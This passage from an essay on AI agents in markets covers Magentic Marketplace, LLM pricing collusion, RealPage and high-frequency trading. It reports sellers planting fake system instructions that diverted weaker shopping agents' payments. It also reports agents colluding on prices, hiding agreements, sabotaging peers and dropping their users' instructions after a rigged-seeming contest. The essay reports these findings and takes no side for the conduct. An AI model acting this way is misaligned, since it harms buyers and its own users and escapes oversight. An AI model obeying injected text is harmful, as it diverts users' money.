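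Free movement can also cause congestion. Suppose 100 people compete for 20 jobs. When a good application takes an evening to write, each person applies for the five jobs they like most, and the average employer reads 25 applications. When an agent can write one in seconds, everyone applies for all 20 jobs, so each employer gets 100 applications, none of which shows that the applicant particularly wants the job. The extra applications don't create more jobs, but an applicant who held back would only hurt their own chances, so this is an arms race even if every agent is honest and polite. Many American firms already report several times as many applications as in earlier years.

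The usual remedy is to charge for each message. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, introduced a system in 2025 that lets site owners charge AI crawlers for access. A tiny fee would be negligible for an agent that checks ten shops for a lamp but would add up for one that checks ten thousand. A site can use such a fee to deal with the traffic without determining whether a visitor is a person or an agent, so it is a much narrower measure than a ban.

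### Shopping in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace*, by Microsoft Research, simulates a market in which every business admits agents. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, send messages, receive offers and pay.

Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. A purchase was worth twice the items' average price to the customer if it met the whole request, and nothing otherwise. If a dish costs $11 on average, a customer who wants live music and pays $10 for the dish gains $12 if the restaurant has music and loses $10 if it doesn't. A business's description often left out the extras, so agents had to ask.

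When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, the leading models still did better than a shopper who bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and never asked about the extras. Agents on both sides can therefore help customers by exchanging information, without bargaining over price.

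When searches returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini contacted all of them, but that did not reliably help.

The agents' tendency to accept the first offer probably explains part of this. They chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 chose the first offer least often, but even in its best setting it did so 60 percent of the time and chose the third 13 percent. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if all the offers are equally good, but a longer list contains more unsuitable businesses, and one of them may answer first. Restaurants would also gain more from replying quickly than from cooking better food, and could end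 up competing on speed as stock traders do.

These models date from 2025, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so current agents may well wait longer before paying. The fault also looks fairly easy to fix, at least in a market like this one. A user could tell the agent to collect three offers before paying, or the marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together.

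The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. The mildest tricks were invented awards and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers. Some descriptions warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others contained text made to look like a system instruction to choose the business being described. In the most aggressive version, a fake emergency alert said that one competitor had closed after an *E. coli* outbreak and that the FBI was investigating others for card fraud.

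Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the attempts at manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini mostly did too, although the fake emergency sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business. The quality gap between agents is therefore larger when sellers cheat than it appeared in Anthropic's friendly office market. This gap would most hurt people who use cheap agents in unpoliced markets, and it gives shops a respectable reason to offer vetted agents of their own.

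### When the seller has an agent too

Each business in the simulation had a price list, but a seller that knows its customers can offer each a different price, which economists call personalised pricing. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023), in which personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19 percent compared with the best single price. More than 60 percent of customers paid less, but those who paid more lost more than the others gained, so the customers' combined surplus fell by 23 percent.

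Buyers in that experiment had no agent. In Xie's model both sides have one, and, as with the bicycle, a sale can fail because the two agents value the item differently. Call the seller's estimate of its value to the buyer *S* and the buyer's own estimate *B*. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of the value, and the buyer insists on a share *σ*. They can trade only if the seller's price is no higher than the buyer's limit:

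(1 − *η*)*S* ≤ (1 − *σ*)*B*

Suppose both shares are 20 percent, the seller's agent estimates that a jacket is worth $100 to the buyer, and the buyer's agent estimates $90. The seller's agent asks for $80 and the buyer's agent will pay at most $72, so the sale fails. With equal shares, the condition reduces to *S* ≤ *B*. If each agent is equally likely to have the higher estimate, half of all sales will fail.

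A more generous promise can allow a sale even when the agents' estimates differ. If the seller promises 30 percent instead of 20, its agent asks for $70 and the buyer's agent accepts. The customer might also buy the jacket for $80 if evidence for the $100 estimate persuades the buyer's agent to raise its own.

Proof that a seller follows its rule can help indirectly by making buyers less defensive, though it does not settle such a disagreement. In one of Xie's numerical examples, buyers who cannot check the seller's rule tell their agents to insist on 25 percent of the value. Once they can check it, they ask for only 5 percent, the seller holds back from high prices, and its payoff rises by 29 percent before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so they are little evidence of how often it would.

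A seller may also hold back because it wants the customer to return. Anderson and Simester (2010) studied customers who had recently paid more for an item that was later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8 percent fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the firm's best customers reacted most strongly. Most people never learn what a shop might have charged them, but an agent can store every price it sees. In Xie's model, even an offer that the buyer's agent rejects can damage the relationship, because it reveals what the seller was willing to try. This gives sellers a reason for restraint only when the agent can tell who made the offer and its user might come back.

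### Leaked budgets and forgotten subscriptions

To shop well, an agent needs information about what its user likes and how much they would pay. The seller would like the same information, and the agent might reveal it, as the GPT-5.5 agent did when it gave away a tenant's budget. Shahidi and colleagues add that a company can sometimes infer a secret from ordinary behaviour. An employer that guessed from someone's vitamin purchases that she was pregnant might offer her a lower salary.

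An agent can protect its user by withholding information or acting anonymously. Disney hid its identity when it bought the land for Walt Disney World so that the owners would not raise their prices, and an agent could do the same for someone buying a sofa. But Perplexity's Assistant works inside the customer's own Amazon account, where the retailer can already see years of purchases. Discretion doesn't help much there, and a price from another shop protects the customer better. A borrowed agent is unlikely to check other shops, and it may tell the seller everything the customer tells it.

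The opposing argument is that companies already profit from what customers fail to notice, and that agents could end this. Many people choose a phone contract that does not suit their usage. An agent can read the whole contract, compare it with last year's bills and cancel an unused subscription. Shahidi and colleagues think the case for agents reducing excess profits is strongest in markets like these.

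Who gains when agents eliminate avoidable fees depends on whether the fees were covering the company's costs or adding to its profit. Suppose a phone company charges everyone $30 a month, and the careless half of its customers pay another $20 in avoidable fees. It takes in an average of $40 per customer. If agents eliminate the fees and the company needs the $40 to cover its costs, it will have to charge everyone $40. Careless customers then save $10 a month, and careful ones, whom the fees had been subsidizing, pay $10 more. If part of the $40 was excess profit, competition could push the price below $40 and leave customers as a group better off.

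A company that depends on fees customers overlook has a strong reason to refuse agents, and it can cite security when it refuses them. If it keeps agents out, careful customers can still find the fees by reading the contract, but those who needed an agent to notice the fees will keep paying them.

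## How pricing software raises prices without an agreement

An agent that compares every lamp shop in town finds no bargain if all the shops charge the same high price. The shops can arrive at that price without an agreement, because each expects the others to match any price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Pricing programs have learned it in simulations without communicating, and data from German petrol stations suggest that it also happens in real markets.

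### Why a shop might not undercut its rival

Two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them $10. Both charge $15, and 100 buyers a week split evenly between them, so each shop makes a profit of $250 a week. If one shop cuts its price to $14.99, all 100 buyers go there and it makes $499 that week. The other shop then drops its price to $10, the first has to match it, and neither makes a profit again.

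Whether the cut is worth it depends on how much the shop cares about the future. Let *δ* be what a dollar of next week's profit is worth to it today. Holding the price at $15 is worth

250 + 250*δ* + 250*δ*² + … = 250 / (1 − *δ*)

while the cut is worth almost $500. Holding the price therefore pays if *δ* is at least ½, meaning that next week's profit counts for at least half as much as this week's. Almost any shop that expects to stay in business meets that condition.

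With five shops, each earns only $100 a week at $15 but could still take almost $500 by undercutting, so *δ* has to be at least 0.8. In general, *n* shops need *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which is one reason collusion gets harder with more sellers.

The week in this example stands for however long the other shop takes to react. If its software checks competitors' prices every few minutes, a shop that undercuts it gets only a few minutes of extra sales before a price war starts. But the other shop can't react to a discount it doesn't see, so personal agents that haggle in private could make tacit collusion harder to sustain, as long as the discounts stay secret.

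### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, updates its estimate of each one's long-run profit, and gradually settles on the most profitable. They could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, its competitors cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again. This punishment is milder than the lamp shops' endless price war, but it also makes undercutting unprofitable.

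Critics doubted that this could happen outside a simulation. The programs need a long period of trial and error, and *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that a real firm would lose so much money in that period that it would go bankrupt or replace its managers. Some of the high prices may also have a cause other than collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites studies in which programs appeared to collude but had not experimented enough to find that a lower price would be more profitable.

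A shop can largely avoid costly training by buying a language model that already knows something about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profit, and it could leave itself notes for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or retaliation.

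For a product that costs $10 to make, the competitive price in this market is about $14.70, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $19.20. The competitive price stays above $10 because the two products differ a little, so some buyers stay with the more expensive one. Fish and colleagues compared two endings for the agent's instructions. The profit wording repeated that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability", while the undercutting wording stated that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

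The undercutting wording led to an average price of about $16.90. The profit wording led to clearly higher prices, some of them above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The agents with the profit wording also knew that undercutting a competitor typically sells more, and said so all 20 times they were asked. The reminder seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to.

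The agents' efforts to avoid a price war explain part of the difference. The researchers rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. The price rose by an average of 39 cents on the same $10 scale. Notes about undercutting lowered it by 38 cents. Both changes are small compared with the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so other causes must also contribute.

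A shopkeeper could raise prices by writing a harmless-looking sentence in a pricing agent's instructions, and asking the model about it would not help much. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit didn't lower prices, although in theory sellers who care little enough about the future should stop colluding. The instruction did not specify how strong the preference should be, and agents wrote about price wars more often when they received it.

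### Newer models and less tidy markets

Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. With the profit wording, the median price was $17.20, a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. Prices were lower overall, but the profit wording again led to higher prices than the undercutting wording. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit wording and 29 percent with the undercutting wording.

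Lee ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current model from each of four companies, set to the least reasoning it allowed. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist. The figure was 72 percent with Gemini and 24 percent with DeepSeek. Haiku got worse deals for Anthropic's employees in Project Deal, so a model can be mediocre at haggling and still be good at keeping prices high.

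The sellers that used GPT-5 nano captured none of the extra profit, and their customers didn't benefit either. Prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so high that the sellers lost money because too many buyers stayed away. Simple programs can also push prices too high. Baronchelli recalls two Amazon booksellers whose software tracked each other's prices in 2011 until a textbook on flies cost $23,698,655.93. If one program always charges a quarter more than the other shop, and the other always charges just under the first, both prices rise every round. A very high price is therefore not enough to show that sellers or their programs are colluding.

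*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect persists when sellers differ, as they would in a real market. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how far above the competitive level prices ended.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
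| One with less data on its competitor's past prices | 7% |
| One on a larger model, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this fits the lamp example. An impatient seller has more reason to undercut, and one that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably punish a cut. Three sellers did better than two, which the simple theory doesn't predict, but they took longer to settle on a price. With five sellers, collusion almost disappeared. Lee's four Claude or Gemini agents sustained collusion better than one would expect from these figures, so the number of sellers at which it breaks down probably depends on the model.

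All of these markets are simple. Demand follows a fixed formula, new firms rarely enter, and the sellers can usually see each other's prices. In Garra's experiment, adding a third seller that priced at random pushed prices below the competitive benchmark. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) raises the more basic objection that researchers don't know what pricing algorithms companies use. The experiments show that ordinary models given ordinary instructions can collude, but they provide little evidence of how often shops' agents do.

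### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each one set its prices. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread. Stations might also have adopted it because they already expected higher margins. To reduce that risk, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand, which the brand's headquarters influences.

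Margins rose only at stations that had competitors nearby. If the software had only judged demand better, margins should have risen at isolated stations too, so this suggests that it affected competition. Where two stations competed with each other, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28 percent, according to a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues. The pump price rises by a much smaller percentage than the margin. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre that cost €1.40, the increase would add just over 2 cents, or 1.6 percent, to the price.

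The study doesn't show how the software did this. The two programs may have learned to respond to each other, as in the simulations, or both stations may have used the same supplier, whose product steered its customers towards higher margins. Which one happened matters little to drivers, but it could determine whether anyone broke the law.

### RealPage and the landlords' data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Landlords gave RealPage information that competitors normally keep from each other, such as the rents in signed leases, and the software used the pooled data to suggest what each landlord should charge. Landlords could set the software to accept the suggestions automatically.

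Suppose a landlord has ten empty flats. If she knows only the advertised rents nearby, she might cut her own to fill them. Pricing software with access to actual leases may show that the buildings around hers are nearly full and getting higher rents than they advertise, and recommend that she wait. If her competitors get similar advice from the same software, none of the landlords has to worry much about being undercut.

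The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the department alleged that landlords' agreements to share sensitive data and use it through RealPage's software had aligned their pricing and weakened competition. Lawyers call such an arrangement a hub and spokes, where the software company is the hub and its customers are the spokes.

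RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Real Estate News (2025) reports that it agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data to set rents and to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. It also agreed not to model areas smaller than a state. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software* adds that certain data used to train the software must be at least a year old and that a court monitor will check compliance. The company paid no penalty in this case, and its lawyer said the government had accepted that the changed product was legal.

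Renters did get money from a separate class action. RealPage and many landlords had denied conspiring to raise rents, but a group of defendants agreed to a $359,925,000 fund for people who had rented in buildings licensed to use the software since October 2018. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved the settlement in autumn 2026. LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states another $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. None of these settlements required a court to decide whether the landlords had broken the law.

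Some states have since made the rules more explicit. A 2025 New York law bars landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that pools data from several landlords. A California law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it also bans pressuring another business into adopting such an algorithm's recommended price. Both laws are aimed at shared software, and neither clearly covers two landlords with separate agents that only read each other's public advertisements.

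### When there is no agreement to find

If the owners of the two lamp shops had phoned each other and agreed to charge $15, they would have committed a crime under American law, but they can legally charge $15 while watching each other's prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and most other countries' competition laws also require some form of agreement or contact between competitors.

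There are good reasons for this rule. Shops have to look at their competitors' prices to compete, because that is how they learn that their own are too high. To forbid tacit collusion, a judge would have to order a shop to ignore those prices or decide what it should have charged. Owners also need to know whether a price is legal before they set it, and a ban on prices that put too little pressure on rivals would be hard to follow.

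Even without direct proof, courts can infer an agreement from similar prices together with other evidence, such as an exchange of private data or decisions that would make no sense unless competitors did the same. RealPage's pooled data gave the government some evidence of this kind. There is much less when two petrol stations use programs that track each other's posted prices.

Companies may still have to answer for software they don't understand. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a company that investigates its agent and finds that it has been avoiding price wars has done nothing clearly illegal by leaving the agent alone, and would lose money by changing the agent's instructions.

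When there is no agreement, authorities mostly have to act on the conditions that make collusion easy. They can block mergers that would leave too few sellers, or restrict the exchange of data. The experiment by Keppo and colleagues gives some support for restricting data, since the price increase fell from 22 to 7 percent when one seller knew less than the other. But the RealPage settlement limits the private data used for every landlord, rather than leaving some with less information than others, and landlords can still see each other's advertised rents.

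Another approach is to make high prices less profitable. Garra deducted expected legal damages from the agents' profits, in proportion to the overcharge, and prices fell close to the competitive level. A warning in the instructions worked less well. Garra could calculate the competitive price from a formula, but a court would have to estimate it for each product and would probably get it wrong fairly often.

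### Agents that cooperate with the other side

When sellers' agents keep prices high, they serve the sellers but harm buyers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that agents can do this with little encouragement. Between three and eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and they agreed on minimum prices by the third. When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. An agreement in a private channel is at least the kind of evidence that competition authorities look for, although agents might learn to hide one in ordinary-looking messages.

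Buyers' agents can also keep prices down without an agreement. Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that higher bids win more auctions bid almost the item's full value, and each made a profit of 0.6 percent of that value per auction. When agents were reminded that lower bids cost less, they often bid well below the item's value, and each made 11.5 percent. If thousands of people bid for used bicycles through similar agents, sellers rather than buyers might need protection.

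Opposing agents could also cooperate at their clients' expense. Unlike two sellers' agents, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can't harm both clients through the price alone, because the price only divides the surplus between them. They can still harm both by closing the bicycle sale quickly without asking about delivery, or by accepting a fee that goes to the maker of both agents.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model worked on the same program. Each was told to rewrite it in a different programming language and did not know about the others. They soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and many sabotaged each other, for example by disabling accounts or disguising their own code as another agent's. With Claude Mythos 5, the most peaceful model, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

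Many of the truces included an apology and a request for a human to step in, which is what most clients would want. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers handed the program to the winner and dropped their own users' instructions. The winner had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

The three orders could not all be carried out, so someone had to lose. A human contractor might have accepted the same contest, but probably would have called the client first. The experiment shows that agents sometimes settle a conflict among themselves at their users' expense. It involved no bargaining or money, so it is much weaker evidence about opposing agents in a sale than the pricing experiments are about sellers.

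A buyer's agent could also favour the seller without any deal between them. Baronchelli describes a study by Laurito and colleagues, who asked AI assistants to choose between comparable products, some described by people and some by language models. The assistants preferred the AI-written descriptions more than human judges did. A shop that lets an AI write its listings might therefore win customers from a better shop whose owner writes her own, even though the customers' agents followed their instructions.

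### The same model on every side

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming task, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. Agents for different people will have different instructions and histories, which should make them less alike, but Anthropic still expects them to behave more similarly than people would.

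Lee's mixed markets offer only limited support for the idea that sellers find it harder to collude when their agents come from different companies. On average, these markets were no more competitive than the ones where every seller used the same model. Only the market with four different models was significantly more competitive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than one would expect from the models in them, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others followed.

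Gemini raised the price first but did not profit much from it. The Claude and DeepSeek agents priced a few cents below it and took a larger share of the extra profit. A law that punished the first seller to raise prices would therefore have fined the one that gained least of the three. Larger differences between programs seem to help buyers more. When Keppo and colleagues set a language model against a Q-learning program, prices ended only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level.

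If a buyer's and a seller's agents run on the same model, they could avoid some of the failed sales in Xie's analysis, because copies that read the same evidence should usually reach similar estimates of an item's value. But the copies also share mistakes. If the old bicycle is a collector's item worth $300 and the model takes it for an ordinary one, the seller's agent will accept $60. If other buyers were using different models, one of their agents might recognise the bicycle and bid more.

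Sharing a model doesn't reliably make agents cooperate either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which badly cut their earnings. In another test, agents that had to share a limited job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, and only 117 were accepted. Automated traders that react in similar ways have also contributed to crashes.

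### Conventions nobody chose

A population of agents can develop habits that none of its members has. Baronchelli and other researchers showed this with the naming game, in which two agents at a time each pick a name and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Whole populations of language-model agents settled on a common name without being told to.

Some populations developed a strong preference for a particular name even though the agents showed none when researchers tested them individually. A small asymmetry in how agents react to experience could produce this. Suppose agents start out equally likely to say either of two names, but after a mismatch are slightly more likely to switch to one than to the other. An agent with no history would show no preference, but in a large group the tendency would build up over many meetings until everyone used the same name.

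Terms of sale could spread the same way. Agents that trade used goods might start with no preference about who pays for delivery, but concede slightly sooner when they act for the buyer. After enough deals, buyers would pay for delivery almost everywhere, and a buyer's agent that asked for anything else would seem unreasonable and lose deals. As Baronchelli warns, someone could inspect every agent separately and still miss the group's preference.

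## High-speed trading and the cost of racing

Share trading has had programs on both sides for longer than almost any other market. People still handled most trades as recently as the 1990s. Trading is now almost entirely electronic, and firms spend heavily to make their programs faster than their competitors'. Many of these firms trade for themselves, unlike personal agents, which act for someone else, but economists have measured their competition for speed unusually well.

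### How a race starts

Anyone who wants to buy a share needs somebody willing to sell it at that moment. Firms called market makers offer to buy and sell shares all day. Suppose a share is worth $10.00, and a market maker offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01 and to buy 1,000 at $9.99. The two-cent gap between these prices is called the spread. Each time an ordinary investor trades 1,000 shares at one of these prices, the market maker earns a cent per share, or $10.

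Then good news raises the share's value to $10.10, and every firm's computer receives it at the same time. The offer to sell at $10.01 is now 9 cents too low, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it while other firms send messages to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If another firm's message arrives first, that firm makes $90 and the market maker loses $90. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

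If the market maker and nine equally fast firms react, the market maker has only one chance in ten of cancelling in time. Doubling the speed of all ten doesn't change those odds, but a firm that doesn't upgrade when the others do will lose every race. Firms therefore have to keep spending on speed, however fast they become.

Ordinary investors pay for this through the spread. Suppose nine of them trade between one piece of news and the next. A firm can be the market maker or one of the nine snipers, and it will switch to whichever role earns more. If *h* is half the spread in cents, the two roles earn the same when

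9*h* − ⁹⁄₁₀ × (10 − *h*) = ¹⁄₁₀ × (10 − *h*)

The left side is the market maker's income from the nine investors minus its expected loss to snipers, and the right side is one sniper's expected winnings. The solution is *h* = 1 cent, as in the example. The investors pay $90 in total, and each of the ten firms expects $9 of it, which it may spend on keeping up with the others. With a different number of firms, the two fractions change but still add up to one, so the spread stays the same. The spread also doesn't depend on the firms' speed, which isn't in the equation.

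### A shorter window and the same prize

This is a simplified version of a model by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They also looked at one real race, between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the price of one moves, the other should follow, and a firm can profit from the gap until it does. The median gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit per gap hardly changed. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

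Competition usually erodes profits, but in high-speed trading it only raised the speed a firm needed to win, because the profit came from exchanges processing orders one by one. Firms now measure their advantage in microseconds (millionths of a second) or less. To gain a few microseconds, they have built microwave links between cities and rented rooftop space near exchanges.

To find out how much all such races cost, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, needed data on the firms that lost them. Ordinary exchange data record only orders that succeed, so a race looks like a single trade. The British financial regulator, where Aquilina and O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message sent to and from the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies during nine weeks of 2015. These included the exchange's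 replies to firms that had tried to take or cancel an offer too late.

The table gives the main results. All but the last two rows are for the FTSE 100, the shares of Britain's hundred largest listed companies.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537, or about one a minute |
| Share of trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Typical winning margin | 5 to 10 microseconds |
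| Average value of winning a race | about £2 |
| Races won by the six most active firms | 82% |
| Fall in investors' trading costs if races stopped | 17% |

At £2 per race, the 537 races a day in a single company's shares are worth over £1,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, a rough figure they extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange. The share of trading volume that takes place in races depends on how a race is defined, and rises to 44 percent if messages up to 3 milliseconds apart count as competing.

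The time margins are so small that chance inside the exchange's computers decides some races. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the first loser's. Firms outside the top six provided 58 percent of the offers taken in races but took about 20 percent, so the fastest firms largely made their money from slower ones.

### Cheaper trading with a wasteful race

Defenders of automated trading reply, with good evidence, that it has made markets cheaper for everyone. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, cites research which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading clearly lowered costs overall.

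They add that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. A program that replaces a human dealer saves a salary and can update its prices all day, and competition makes firms pass much of that saving on to investors. Making the program ten microseconds faster mainly changes which firm wins the race. Investors can therefore pay much less than they did in 1990 but still more than necessary.

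Investors in the London data paid a little over £3 in spread on a £10,000 trade, and races accounted for about 50p of that. Few people would notice 50p, but a pension fund that trades £10 billion a year would pay £500,000. Snipers may help prices reflect news sooner, as the defenders could also argue, but only by a few microseconds at most, because the news in these races is public and the market maker is already trying to correct its own price.

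### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose keeping the trading programs but changing how the exchange processes orders. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to anyone, and treats them all as simultaneous. It then finds the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer, and makes all the trades at that price.

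This gives the market maker time to cancel its old offer. A firm with a 10-microsecond lead could still take that offer if the news came in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, but that is one ten-thousandth of the interval.

Even then, the snipers would have to compete on price. Suppose the offer of 1,000 shares at $10.01 is still there at the time of the auction, and three firms want all of them. In a continuous market, each bids $10.01 and the fastest gets the shares. In the auction, a firm that bids $10.01 will probably lose, so the three firms bid $10.06, $10.08 and $10.09. Buyers want exactly 1,000 shares only at a price between $10.08 and $10.09. If the exchange picks the middle, $10.085, the market maker loses $15 instead of $90. More bidders would push the price closer to $10.10. With less to lose, market makers can afford a narrower spread.

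Batch auctions delay trading, since an order waits half the interval on average and no new price can form until the next auction. A long interval lets prices go out of date, while a very short one doesn't fully end the race for speed. Aldridge cites a model by Du and Zhu (2017), in which markets should trade much more often than news arrives if nobody can predict when it will come. Their result counts more against long intervals than against intervals of tenths of a second.

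### What exchanges have tried

The largest test comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. In *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) compared the exchange's 100 largest companies with similar ones in South Korea, where the trading rules did not change.

As the theory predicts, market makers lost more from prices moving against them right after a trade, and this part of investors' trading costs rose by 36 percent. The rest, which covers market makers' other expenses and their profits, fell by 11 percent. It had been the larger part, so total costs rose by only about 5 percent. The increase came from heavily traded shares, while for other shares the two changes cancelled out. How well prices reflected information did not clearly change.

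Others have reached different conclusions about the same switch. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports lower spreads and more than twice as many shares on offer. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an obvious interest in the result. Indriawan and colleagues found wider spreads and slightly fewer shares on offer after adjusting for the changes in Korea. More recently, Yi-Tsung Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026), as summarised by Aldridge, found that the switch improved trading in small and medium-sized companies, made little difference to how efficiently the largest were priced, and helped fast traders most. They also found that individual investors in the smaller companies lost more than before.

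The pandemic also began in the middle of the experiment, and the Korean comparison can only partly correct for that. Taiwan's auctions were also five seconds apart, rather than the tenth of a second Budish and colleagues have in mind, so they delayed trades much more. The academic results suggest that batching is most useful for heavily traded shares, where races are common, and may do harm where trades are rare.

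European exchanges run periodic auctions beside their continuous markets, but these are a poor test of the idea because they take their prices from the continuous market instead of replacing it. According to ESMA (2019), the European market regulator, the auctions grew quickly after new rules capped "dark" trading, in which offers stay hidden. The regulator examined whether traders were using the auctions to get round the cap. Aldridge reports that it found 99.9 percent of the orders were tied to prices set elsewhere. Even so, *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links the auctions to smaller losses for market makers.

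The American exchange IEX uses a simpler measure, delaying every incoming order by 350 microseconds. This gives the exchange time to update orders that automatically follow the market price before a sniper reaches them. Because the delay is the same for everyone, it doesn't change who arrives first.

Exchanges have little reason to go further, because they earn fees on trading volume and races create volume. After Taiwan's switch, the value of trading rose by more than 80 percent, according to The Taiwan Monthly, the exchange's newsletter. Much of that could be due to the pandemic, but Indriawan and colleagues also found an increase and think latency arbitrage probably drove it. Individual firms can't end the race by holding back, since a slow firm loses, so the exchange or a regulator has to change the rule.

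### When programs react to each other

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Baronchelli describes this "flash crash" as an interaction between a large automated selling program and high-frequency traders. Aldridge cites a study which found that those traders made the crash worse, as offers to trade disappeared, but did not start it.

Suppose, for example, that buyers stand ready to take 1,000 shares at each cent below $10. A sale of 5,000 shares then lowers the price by about 5 cents. A market maker's program can detect that prices are falling quickly, but not whether the cause is bad news or just a big seller, so the safe response is to withdraw its offers to buy. If nine tenths of the offers vanish, the same sale lowers the price by 50 cents. This larger drop looks even more like bad news, so more programs withdraw or start selling.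 The programs together cause the fall, even though each is protecting its owner sensibly.

The two Amazon booksellers' programs did something similar with the textbook on flies, but more slowly and with the price rising instead of falling. If the price rose by a quarter each round, a $40 book would pass $23 million after about 60 rounds. Either program would have looked reasonable if tested against a rival with a fixed price. The booksellers' mistake also cost much less than the 2010 crash, because nobody had to buy the book, while people traded shares at the wrong prices during the crash.

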